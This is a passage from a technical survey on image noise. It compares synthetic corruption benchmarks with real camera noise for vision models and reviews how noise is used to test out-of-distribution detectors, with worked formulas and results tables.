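By that measure, the strongest shot noise on MMBench removed about 11% of the image's contribution for the Qwen models, 27% for the InternVL models and 29% for Gemma. A fall of 12 points from a clean score of 87% is more serious than it looks, because the models could score about 40% without any picture.

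The correction becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. The smallest Qwen model gained only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, or about 38 of the 532 questions, so a few lucky answers change the result a lot. Its average over all 133 corrupted settings was −6.8%, meaning it scored slightly higher with damaged images than with clean ones. MMMU-Pro therefore cannot measure that model's robustness to noise, even with more noise types and levels.

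## Whether synthetic noise predicts performance on real images

A camera produces noise while it measures light, before its software turns the measurements into a picture. Benchmarks like ImageNet-C add noise to the finished picture instead. For someone who wants to use a model in poor light, a good benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how the model will do on real photographs.

### How a camera produces noise

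The photon count at each pixel varies by chance. If a pixel detects 100 photons on average, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, so the signal is 10 times the noise. With 10,000 photons the standard deviation is 100, and the signal is 100 times the noise.

The electronics add read noise when they measure the photon count. If this noise has a standard deviation of 5 photons, its variance adds to that of the shot noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio at 100 photons falls from 10 to 100/√(100 + 25) = 8.9. At 10,000 photons the ratio only falls from 100 to 99.9, so read noise matters mainly in low light.

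The camera then multiplies the signal by a gain, which photographers set with the ISO number. Let K be the number of photons that the camera records as white. A spot with brightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives Kx photons on average. With read noise r, the variance of the count is Kx + r², and dividing the count by K gives

variance = x/K + r²/K² = a·x + b.

This is the Poisson–Gaussian model, which Foi and colleagues fitted to raw sensor data in 2008. Raising the ISO tenfold divides K by 10, which multiplies a by 10 and, if r stays the same, b by 100.

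Several processing steps follow, and each changes the noise. Most sensors have a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, so the camera has to estimate the other two colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. If it averages two neighbours, the estimate has half the noise variance of either, and its noise correlates at 0.71 with the noise in each. Gamma correction then brightens the dark values, roughly by raising x to the power 1/2.2. Denoising smooths out fine grain, along with some real detail, and often leaves soft blotches. JPEG compression comes last.

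ImageNet-C's noises differ from the noise in a finished photograph in three ways. They are independent from pixel to pixel, no denoising follows them, and most depend on brightness in the wrong way. Gamma correction amplifies small changes in dark values and shrinks them in bright ones, which almost exactly cancels the growth of photon noise with brightness. Photon noise in a finished photograph is therefore about equally strong everywhere, and read noise makes the dark areas noisier. ImageNet-C adds its shot noise after gamma correction, so the dark areas stay the cleanest. Its Gaussian noise is more realistic in this respect.

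### How strong camera noise is

The same model gives a rough idea of realistic strengths. The table shows the noise in a mid-grey area (x = 0.2, stored as 0.48) after gamma correction, with a read noise of 5 photons. Demosaicing and denoising would usually reduce it below these values.

| Photons recorded as white | Standard deviation in the stored image |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 |
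| 100 | 0.073 |

Even when white corresponds to only 100 photons, the noise in mid-grey is slightly below 0.08, the mildest Gaussian strength in ImageNet-C. Dark areas are much noisier. At that light level, a read error of one standard deviation raises a black pixel to 0.26.

*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) uses strengths in this range to benchmark crowd-counting models. Its Gaussian noise represents read noise and has standard deviations of 0.010, 0.025 and 0.050. A separate low-light corruption darkens the image to 60%, 40% or 20% of its brightness and adds photon noise and read noise.

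The Gaussian noise was weak, but it still raised the counting error by 82% on average across 26 models, four datasets and the three strengths. Of the other 22 corruptions, only distant blur, overexposure and haze raised it more. Noise is probably so harmful here because a head in a dense crowd covers very few pixels. In one of the datasets, neighbouring heads are typically about 17 pixels apart. Realistic noise that hardly affects the recognition of a dog can therefore cause large errors in a model that counts heads.

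### A noise model that depends on brightness

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, designed a noise that is strongest in dark areas, as it is in real photographs. A pixel value x becomes

x′ = log₂(2ˣ + w(L + C)),

where w sets the strength, and L and C are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All three colours of a pixel share the same L, which produces grey grain. Each colour has its own C, which produces coloured grain. For small w, the logarithm makes the noise on black about twice as large as on white. The formula still treats every pixel independently and includes no denoising, so it corrects only the dependence on brightness.

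They tested 12 segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The score is the mean intersection over union, which is calculated for each class as the area where the prediction and the truth agree divided by the area that either covers, then averaged over the classes. The table shows five of the networks, with noise scores averaged over the three mildest levels.

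| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Speckle | Brightness-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 13.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 16.6 | 26.9 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 32.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 29.7 |

All 12 networks did much better on the brightness-dependent noise than on Gaussian noise, but the new noise was also much weaker, so this does not mean that realistic noise is easier. The new noise has signal-to-noise ratios of 20.5, 18.6 and 14.4 dB at its three levels, compared with 13.2, 9.9 and 6.8 dB for the Gaussian noise, so even its strongest level is weaker than the mildest Gaussian one.

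Speckle noise is a more informative comparison. It was also stronger than the new noise at each level, by 3.5 to 4.6 dB, yet four of the 12 networks, including PSPNet, scored higher on it than on the new noise. Speckle noise leaves dark areas almost clean, and the Cityscapes images are fairly dark, so for some networks the location of the noise mattered more than its total amount.

Gaussian noise predicted fairly well which networks would perform best under the brightness-dependent noise. Across the 12 networks, the rank correlation between scores on the two noises is about 0.82. The correlation between scores on clean images and scores under brightness-dependent noise is only about 0.48, mainly because GSCNN, the best network on clean images, was among the worst on noisy ones. So a crude noise test can help in choosing between models even if its scores are a poor guide to the accuracy to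 expect. But both noises are synthetic and independent from pixel to pixel, so this is an easy test of whether performance on one noise predicts performance on another.

### Photographs taken with different camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used a real camera. They showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, from 200 classes, on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the room lights on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. For the test half, they took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure and one with each of 27 manual settings, which combine:

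- ISO 250, 2,000 or 16,000
- a shutter time of 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1000 of a second
- an aperture of f/5, f/9 or f/16.

The images in ImageNet-ES have real noise and real camera processing, but noise is only one of several things that change between them. Recorded brightness rises by a factor of about 160,000 from the darkest setting to the brightest, so many images are nearly black or nearly white. A low score on ImageNet-ES may therefore have more to do with bad exposure than with noise.

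The existing images would allow a better test of noise. At the same aperture, images taken at ISO 2,000 with a shutter time of 1/60 second differ in brightness by a factor of about two from those taken at ISO 16,000 with 1/1000 second. The sensor receives about one-seventeenth as much light at the second setting, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of at least four. A difference in accuracy between these two settings would be mostly due to noise.

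A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the room's lighting. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, from subjects that only reflect light. It has 192,000 images under six lighting conditions, with the same 27 manual settings. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 12 models they tested on both datasets. "Manual" is the average accuracy over the 27 settings.

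| Model | Original images | ES, automatic | ES, manual | Diverse, automatic | Diverse, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 with heavy augmentation | 87.0% | 53.2% | 61.4% | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

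These losses are probably far larger than most camera users would see on ordinary snapshots. On the screen pictures, most models did worse with automatic exposure than with a manual setting picked at random, probably because a bright screen in a dark room makes the camera's light meter misread the scene.

In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, which classified 87.6% of the original images correctly. With automatic exposure, its accuracy was 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on the Diverse set. Accuracy rose to 82.5% and 61.1% when the system took a picture at each of 27 exposure settings and kept the one on which a version of CLIP was most confident. The model was the same, so most of the loss on the screen pictures in ImageNet-ES came from how the camera took them.

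### Whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over

Baek, Park and colleagues also tested whether training that helps on ImageNet-C helps on real captures. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on about 1,000 ImageNet images, altered in different ways. DeepAugment and AugMix, the heavy augmentations in the table, distort training images with synthetic transformations. For the last two rows, they replaced half of the training images with real captures.

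| Further training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Also simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Crops and flips, half real captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All augmentations, half real captures | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding the heavy augmentations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. Adding real captures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points but on ImageNet-C by only 0.8. Taken alone, these results suggest that the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

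However, another result from Baek and colleagues contradicts it. A ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 11.2 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 over the manual settings of ImageNet-ES, and 21.1 points more accurate with automatic exposure. On the Diverse set, it even beat SwinV2-B, which is larger and does better on clean images.

Two differences could explain the conflict. The ready-made model was fully trained with the augmentations, while 1,000 images may be too few for a network to learn much from them. The paper also lists a larger training set for that model, so some of its gain may come from extra data. Training two networks from scratch on the same images, one with the augmentations and one without, would settle the question. Until then, the large gain is at least good evidence against the claim that heavy synthetic augmentation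 is useless on real photographs.

The evidence is less encouraging for re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics, which worked well on ImageNet-C. When Baek, Han and colleagues applied that method to automatic-exposure captures, it lowered accuracy in three of four cases:

| Network and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-ES | 39.2% | 34.2% |
| ResNet-18, Diverse | 13.1% | 20.0% |
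| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet-ES | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Diverse | 19.9% | 17.5% |

(Another table in the paper gives 51.2% for the third starting figure, which would make the loss larger.) New statistics cannot restore detail where the camera recorded pure white.

Im and colleagues found something similar when they imitated exposure changes digitally. They tested seven methods that adapt CLIP at test time by comparing several altered copies of each picture. Adding copies with different brightness, hue and saturation lowered accuracy for all seven methods on ImageNet-ES and for six on the Diverse set. Brightening an image file does not produce the same picture as a longer exposure.

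The newest encoder in any of these studies is DINOv2, from 2023, so they also do not show how well DINOv3 or a current vision-language model performs on real low-light photographs.

### Whether noise robustness predicts robustness to other changes

Real images also differ from training images in ways unrelated to noise, such as unusual objects, backgrounds and viewpoints. Many researchers hoped that models robust to synthetic corruptions would also be robust to these changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

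A better model usually does better on every test set, so they separated robustness from general accuracy. They first plotted the accuracy of ordinary models on the standard test set against their accuracy on a shifted one and fitted a curve β. The effective robustness of a model is

(accuracy on the shifted set) − β(accuracy on the standard set).

If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test set usually get 68% on the shifted one, a model that gets 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

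Taori and colleagues used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set, a new collection of photographs made by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. The team concluded that robustness to synthetic changes does not imply robustness to natural ones.

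That conclusion needs two qualifications. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about 2 points, which left very little variation for any test to predict. Also, none of the natural test sets consisted of noisy photographs. A model's ability to handle noise may still be a good predictor of how it handles photographs taken in dark rooms, even if it doesn't predict how it handles odd viewpoints.

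In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argued that synthetic augmentation can help with some natural shifts. They introduced DeepAugment and ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues confirmed the result with their own measure, effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix scored 11.2 points and one adversarially trained model scored 22.7.

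The two papers are compatible because they tested different shifts. Paintings change the texture of objects, and both heavy augmentation and adversarial training discourage a network from relying on fine texture. Noise also disrupts fine texture, so a noise test should predict performance on paintings better than on ImageNetV2, a new set of ordinary photographs with unaltered texture.

### Whether clean accuracy is enough

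Noise tests would add little if accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on noisy ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared clean and shifted accuracy for many kinds of shift, using more than 3,000 models. They rescaled each accuracy with the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They then fitted a straight line and calculated R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

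| Training set | Shifted test set | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise, independent at each pixel | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the images | 0.93 |

Clean accuracy was a very good predictor of accuracy on most of these sets but a poor one under ordinary Gaussian noise. The last row, for noise with the same covariance as the images, helps explain why. This noise has the same correlations between pixels as ordinary pictures, so it looks like smooth patches of colour instead of fine grain. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy under it nearly as well as it did for brightness.

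A simple case shows how the covariance matters. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. If the totals for each class follow a normal distribution, its accuracy is

Φ(m/s),

where m is the distance from the average total of a class to the boundary at zero, and s is the standard deviation of the totals. Take two classifiers that both have m = 2 and s = 1. Each is right on 97.7% of clean images.

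Independent noise with variance 1 in every pixel adds the sum of the squared weights to s², the variance of the classifier's score. If that sum is 1 for classifier A and 9 for classifier B, their accuracies fall to Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% and Φ(2/√10) = 73.6%. B has large weights on differences that hardly vary in clean images, such as those between neighbouring pixels, so its sensitivity to independent noise can't be detected from its clean accuracy. Noise with the same covariance as the images adds 1 to s² for both classifiers, so both accuracies fall to 92.1%.

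Independent noise can therefore expose a weakness that a test on clean images misses. But in finished photographs, demosaicing, denoising and compression make the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. If Miller and colleagues' explanation is right, clean accuracy should predict performance on real noisy photographs better than it predicts performance on the benchmark's Gaussian noise. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The link between clean and corrupted accuracy was also stronger on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, so the low figure of 0.44 should not be applied to larger images.

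Results on newer models support a middle position. Hasan and Peng conclude that clean accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted images, since the best model on clean images was also the best on corrupted ones in only one of their four datasets. This test is strict because the leading models often have very similar scores. On JHU-Crowd++, the largest of the datasets, the rank correlation between clean error and average corrupted error across the 26 models is about 0.87. Clean accuracy is therefore useful there for ruling out weak models, but not for choosing among the best. The average covers all 23 corruptions, so the correlation for noise alone may differ.

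OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g differ in accuracy by only 0.2 points on the original images, but by 17 points on the real captures in the Diverse set with automatic exposure. Someone choosing between them for a camera in poor light would learn almost nothing from their clean accuracy, but a few hundred labelled pictures from that camera would be enough to reveal a gap of that size.

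## Noise in out-of-distribution detection

Research on out-of-distribution detection uses noise in two ways. Some tests give a detector images of pure noise, which show no object, and count an error each time it accepts one. Others add noise to a photograph of a known class, such as a frog, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept the result. Both can appear in a results table as "Gaussian noise", but a good score on pure noise is very weak evidence of how a detector handles noisy photographs.

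### The softmax score and AUROC

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging an image as out-of-distribution when its largest softmax probability is below a threshold. With three classes, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.94, and logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 give 0.51.

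The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more anomalous than a random familiar image (one from a known class). Suppose three familiar images have maximum probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60, and two outliers have 0.75 and 0.40. The outlier has the lower probability in five of the six possible pairs of a familiar image and an outlier, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

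AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. Many papers therefore also report the false acceptance rate, which is the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. A lower rate is better.

### Images of pure noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector on photographs of scenes and on random noise. In the table, "confidence" is the classifier's average maximum softmax probability on the outliers.

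| Training images | Outliers | AUROC | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 91% | 56% |

The digit classifier's confidence averaged 91% on images that contained no digit. The detector still worked fairly well because the classifier's confidence on real digits was usually even higher.

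Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved the softmax score with a method called ODIN. It divides all logits by a large number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. For large T the maximum probability is approximately

(1/k)(1 + (largest logit − average logit)/T),

so the score depends on how far the largest logit stands above the average. ODIN also changes every pixel value by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the maximum probability. This tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of outliers.

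Each value in the Gaussian images is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clipped to the range 0 to 1. About 62% of the values end up at exactly 0 or 1. The table gives false acceptance rates for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, first with the plain softmax score and then with ODIN.

| Outliers | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 95.4% → 0.2% | 99.2% → 1.0% |
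| Uniform noise | 88.3% → 0.5% | 98.2% → 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% → 44.3% | 79.2% → 55.9% |
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 83.3% → 44.0% | 82.2% → 56.5% |

Pure noise had been the hardest outlier to detect and became the easiest with ODIN, which still accepted about half of the real pictures. An average over all four rows would therefore exaggerate the progress on real pictures. Tuning also helped the noise results, since Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier set.

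The Wide ResNet's plain softmax score accepted 99.2% of Gaussian images, yet its AUROC was 84.3%. Both figures are possible if noise images all get about the same confidence, which is plausible because they are statistically alike. If that shared confidence is higher than the confidence of 16% of familiar images, the AUROC is 84%, but a threshold that rejects only the lowest 5% of familiar images accepts all the noise.

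### Training with outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure about unfamiliar images. Their method adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss on labelled images + λ × (cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the classifier's output on outliers).

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. For images, λ was 0.5 and the training outliers were varied web images that included none of the test outliers. One type of test outlier was Rademacher noise, in which every value takes one of two extremes with equal probability. On the 0 to 1 scale, this is impulse noise with a replaced fraction of 1. The table shows AUROC before and after the extra training.

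| Classifier trained on | Gaussian noise | Rademacher noise | Average over all outlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% → 99.6% | 79.9% → 99.8% | 89.3% → 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.7% → 95.7% | 79.4% → 93.0% | 73.1% → 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 33.7% → 76.5% | 62.0% → 65.1% | 64.9% → 92.2% |
| Places365 | 72.2% → 93.5% | 47.7% → 90.2% | 66.5% → 90.6% |

An AUROC of 33.7% means that the Tiny ImageNet classifier was usually more confident about Gaussian noise than about real images. After training, its AUROC was at least 97.9% on every set of real pictures but only 65.1% on Rademacher noise. The score accounted for part of the remaining weakness. Replacing the maximum probability with a measure of how far all the probabilities are from being equal raised the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%.

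Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using noisy versions of the training images as outliers during training. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

### Why pure noise is a weak test

Independent noise is easy to recognise without a neural network because neighbouring pixel values are strongly correlated in photographs but not in the noise. A few lines of code that measure this correlation would reject nearly all such noise, but they would accept a photograph of an unknown animal.

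A detector can score perfectly on Gaussian noise and still fail on other outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested PixelCNN++, a density model that estimates how probable an image is, given its training images, and treats improbable images as outliers. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 100% on Gaussian noise but 44.2% on Rademacher noise and 15.8% on photographs of house numbers.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, since a detector that accepts pure noise has an obvious defect. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) includes 17 "unit tests" of 400 synthetic images each, among them uniform, Gaussian and Rademacher noise, shuffled pixels, stripes, and plain black, white or grey. The Gaussian images are centred on mid-grey, with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5, so the mildest are almost plain grey. A detector fails a test if its false acceptance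 rate exceeds 10%.

The same paper introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, all checked by hand to exclude objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives false acceptance rates for two encoders pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, scaled by the spread of the training features. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features mainly vary. The cosine score compares the direction of the feature vector with those of the class averages.

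| Encoder and score | NINCO | Black | Grey | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, softmax | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 41.2% |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ConvNeXt, ViM did better than softmax on photographs but accepted every black image and 41% of the Rademacher noise. A broken or covered camera can produce a black image, so this failure could matter in practice. ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis score each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 models.

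Bitterwolf and colleagues found the opposite pattern with CLIP. When it classified images by comparing them with class names, it did well on the unit tests but was not competitive on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore report the number of failed tests separately and do not average results on synthetic images with results on photographs.

### Should a detector flag noisy photographs?

As the fraction of pixel values replaced by impulse noise rises from 0 to 1, a photograph of a frog gradually turns into Rademacher noise. Researchers agree that a detector should accept the original photograph and reject the pure noise, but they disagree about the images in between.

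*ClusterMine* (2025), which proposes a detector based on CLIP, holds that a detector should be sensitive to new classes and robust to covariate shift, such as noise. On this view, if a classifier can still recognize a frog in a noisy image, rejecting the image discards a correct answer. A detector that reacts to noise might also reject most images a camera takes at night.

The opposing view is that a detector should flag the images that the model gets wrong, including those with noise or other covariate shifts. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, describes a move in recent research towards this approach, called failure detection. Researchers do not always hold to one view. Hendrycks and Dietterich treat an image with speckle noise as a member of its original class in ImageNet-C, but they and Mazeika used speckle-noised images as outliers for choosing settings in their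 work on Outlier Exposure.

Neither flagging every noisy image nor accepting every image of a known class works well at all noise strengths. The concept-based model DCBM classifies 54% of ImageNet photographs correctly under Gaussian noise at level 1 and 5% at level 5. The first rule would discard 54 correct answers per hundred images at level 1, and the second would let through 95 wrong ones at level 5. Failure detection, which tries to reject only the images a classifier gets wrong, avoids both problems in principle. However, the right decision then depends on the classifier, because an image that one model should reject may be easy for a better one.

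The choice of view also affects which encoder looks best. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests encoders by adding blur and noise with standard deviation 0.1 to familiar images and measuring how much the detector's score changes. The paper treats a large change as useful because it predicts that the detector will flag corrupted images. By this test DINOv2 is "nearly blind to corruptions", although it leads in detecting new classes. This insensitivity is an advantage for someone who wants the detector to accept noisy images of familiar classes.

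### Full-spectrum detection

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues count noisy images of known classes as in-distribution and offer a standard test and a "full-spectrum" test. In the standard test for ImageNet, detectors must separate 45,000 clean validation images from "near" outliers, which are hard to tell from familiar images, and "far" outliers, which are easier. With a ResNet-50, the softmax score has an AUROC of 76.0% on near outliers and 85.2% on far ones. ASH, which prunes and rescales the network's features, reaches 78.2% and 95.7%.

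The full-spectrum test keeps the same outliers but adds three sets of shifted images to the familiar ones. One is a random sample of 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity level. The others are ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, and ImageNetV2, which contains newly collected photographs. A detector's score falls if it rates a noisy image of a dog as more likely to be an outlier than an image of an unknown animal. Zhang and colleagues found this test a significant challenge for all current methods. Training with altered images helped in both tests. In the standard one, for example, AugMix raised ASH's AUROC on near outliers from 78.2% to 82.2%.

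A full-spectrum score barely reflects how well a detector handles noise, which has to be measured on the noisy images alone. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise account for 15 of the 75 combinations, or about 2,000 images. The 95,000 familiar images also include 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNetV2, so only about 2% of the total are noisy. The AUROC of a mixed set is the weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts, so if a detector's AUROC on the noisy images fell from 85% to 50%, the total would drop by only 0.7 points.

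*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives separate results for heavily corrupted images, though not for noise alone. The table shows AUROC averaged over five outlier datasets, and the results for corrupted images are also averaged over all 15 corruptions at level 5. The energy score is −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)), which is low when at least one logit is high.

| Encoder | Score | Clean | Corrupted |
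|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Softmax | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| ViT-Tiny | Energy | 84.8% | 61.2% |
| Swin-T | Softmax | 84.3% | 63.4% |
| Swin-T | Energy | 89.8% | 68.4% |

Both scores lost more than 20 points, and on ViT-Tiny the softmax score was not much better than guessing. The energy score stayed four to five points ahead, so the two scores ranked the same on clean and corrupted images. The paper's detector, DART, tracks how the direction in feature space that separates familiar images from outliers shifts as the test data change. With CLIP as the encoder, DART's AUROC under corruption was 12.1 points higher than the best earlier method's.

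### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

A model in use collects images that nobody has labelled. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe them as a mixture:

P(wild) = (1 − a − b) P(ordinary) + a P(shifted) + b P(new classes).

Here a is the share of images from known classes under covariate shift, such as noisy images of frogs, and b is the share of images from new classes. The SCONE method learns from this mixture to classify the noisy frog images and reject those from new classes.

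SCONE builds on an earlier method, WOODS, which flags an image if its energy is above 0. An image with three logits of −2 has an energy of 0.90 and is flagged, while one with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of −4.07 and is accepted. WOODS trains the network to flag as many wild images as possible, as long as it accepts nearly all the labelled clean images and classifies them correctly. The wild set also contains noisy frog images, so WOODS tends to place its boundary close to the clean images and leave the noisy ones outside. This also lowers the noisy images' logits for their correct class and causes classification errors.

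SCONE adds one requirement: labelled clean images must have an energy below a chosen negative number, the margin. A case with two classes shows why this helps. Let the logits be f/2 and −f/2, so that the sign of f decides the class. The energy is

−log(exp(f/2) + exp(−f/2)),

and it is low only if f is far from 0. Suppose noise moves an image by at most a distance d in feature space, and f changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If |f| is greater than Ld for the clean image, the noisy version must get the same label. With L = 2 and d = 1.5, |f| has to exceed 3, which requires an energy below −1.55.

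Bai and colleagues first tested SCONE on handwritten digits. The wild mixture was 30% ordinary digits, 40% pictures of clothing and 30% digits from MNIST-C, whose corruptions include shot and impulse noise. SCONE classified 96.5% of the corrupted digits correctly, compared with 88.1% for WOODS, and accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 97.8%. On shifted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 52.8% with WOODS to 84.7% with SCONE.

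These are large gains, but the wild images contain the same kind of shift as the test images. SCONE is therefore better suited to a system already in use than to one whose future noise is unknown. The argument for it also depends on noisy images staying close to clean ones in feature space, which is less plausible when the noise is strong.

### How the chosen strength can reorder detectors

Suppose researchers want a detector to flag noisy photographs. On clean images, its scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Noise raises the mean to m and leaves the spread unchanged. The difference between the scores of a random noisy image and a random clean one then has mean m and standard deviation √2, so

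AUROC = Φ(m/√2).

Suppose one detector reacts strongly to faint noise but only slightly more strongly to heavy noise, while another's reaction grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise.

| Gaussian standard deviation | m for A | m for B | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (level 1) | 1.20 | 0.64 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.18 (level 3) | 1.40 | 1.44 | 84% | 85% |
| 0.38 (level 5) | 1.60 | 3.04 | 87% | 98% |

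Detector A's AUROC is 13 points higher than B's at level 1, about equal at level 3, and 11 points lower at level 5. The average over the three levels is 84% for A and 83% for B, which hides these differences. Someone who wants noisy images accepted would instead prefer the detector whose AUROC is closer to 50%.

### Testing a batch instead of one image

Noise that is too faint to detect in one image may be easy to detect in a hundred. A two-sample test compares a batch of new images with a reference sample and asks whether both could come from the same distribution. One simple version works as follows:

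1. Run both groups through a classifier and reduce each image to one number, such as its maximum softmax probability.
2. Calculate the difference between the two group averages.
3. Put all the numbers together, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value. If it is below a chosen limit, often 0.05, conclude that the distribution has changed.

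Suppose four reference images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92, and four new ones score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. There are 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two labelled groups of four. Only two of them put the four highest scores in one group and the four lowest in the other, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting changes in image data, including added Gaussian noise. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected. Two-sample tests worked best when a pretrained classifier first reduced each image to a short list of numbers.

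A rough calculation shows how strength, share and sample size trade off. Let m be the shift that noise causes in an image's score, in standard deviations, and let s be the share of new images with noise. The average of the new group then shifts by sm. To detect this 80% of the time with a p-value limit of 0.05, each group needs about

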